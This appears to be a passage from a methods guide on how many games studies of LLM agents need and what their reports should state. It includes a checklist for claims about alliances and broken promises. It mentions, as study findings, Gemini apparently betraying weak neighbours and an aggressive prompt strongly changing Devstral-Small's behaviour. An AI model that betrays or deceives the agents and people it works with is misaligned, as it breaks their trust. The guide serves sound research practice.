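Small studies are the right choice when researchers don't yet know what to measure. Five games can reveal that a harness cuts off long answers, that a judge treats every suggestion as a promise, or that one model never writes to its neighbours. Researchers should find such problems before spending $6,000 on 126 games.

A few games can also detect a very large effect, like that of the aggressive prompt on Devstral-Small. Proof that a behaviour is possible may be enough for a developer deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account. A small study can suggest hypotheses for a larger one. If Gemini seems to betray weak neighbours and spare strong ones in eight games, the researchers can register that as a hypothesis and test it in new games. Testing it in the same eight games wouldn't confirm it, because the hypothesis came from them.

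A small study can report what happened in its games and give the interval for each rate, however wide, but it would be a mistake to rank the models by loyalty.

### What a report should state

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of groups of agents who must contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster, is a good example of how to report the number of games. One table lists the number of games in every part of the study, the number per model and the number of decisions. It shows that the 33,000 decisions in the self-play experiment come from 550 games, with only ten for each model at each level of risk. The paper also states that its experiments with two models balance the seats only when the results are pooled.

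For a claim about alliances, a report should state:

- the exact claim, including the seats, opponents, rules and prompts that it covers
- the number of games behind every figure, and the number excluded and why
- the exact versions of the players and the judge, with the dates of the games
- how the researchers assigned seats and chose opponents, and how many different sets of opponents each model met
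- what counts as a broken promise, and how often the judge agreed with people for each model
- the size of each difference with its confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole games or tables
- the number of comparisons made, including those that found nothing, and the correction used
- the planned number of games, the stopping rule, and any changes from the registered plan
- where readers can find the code and the complete logs
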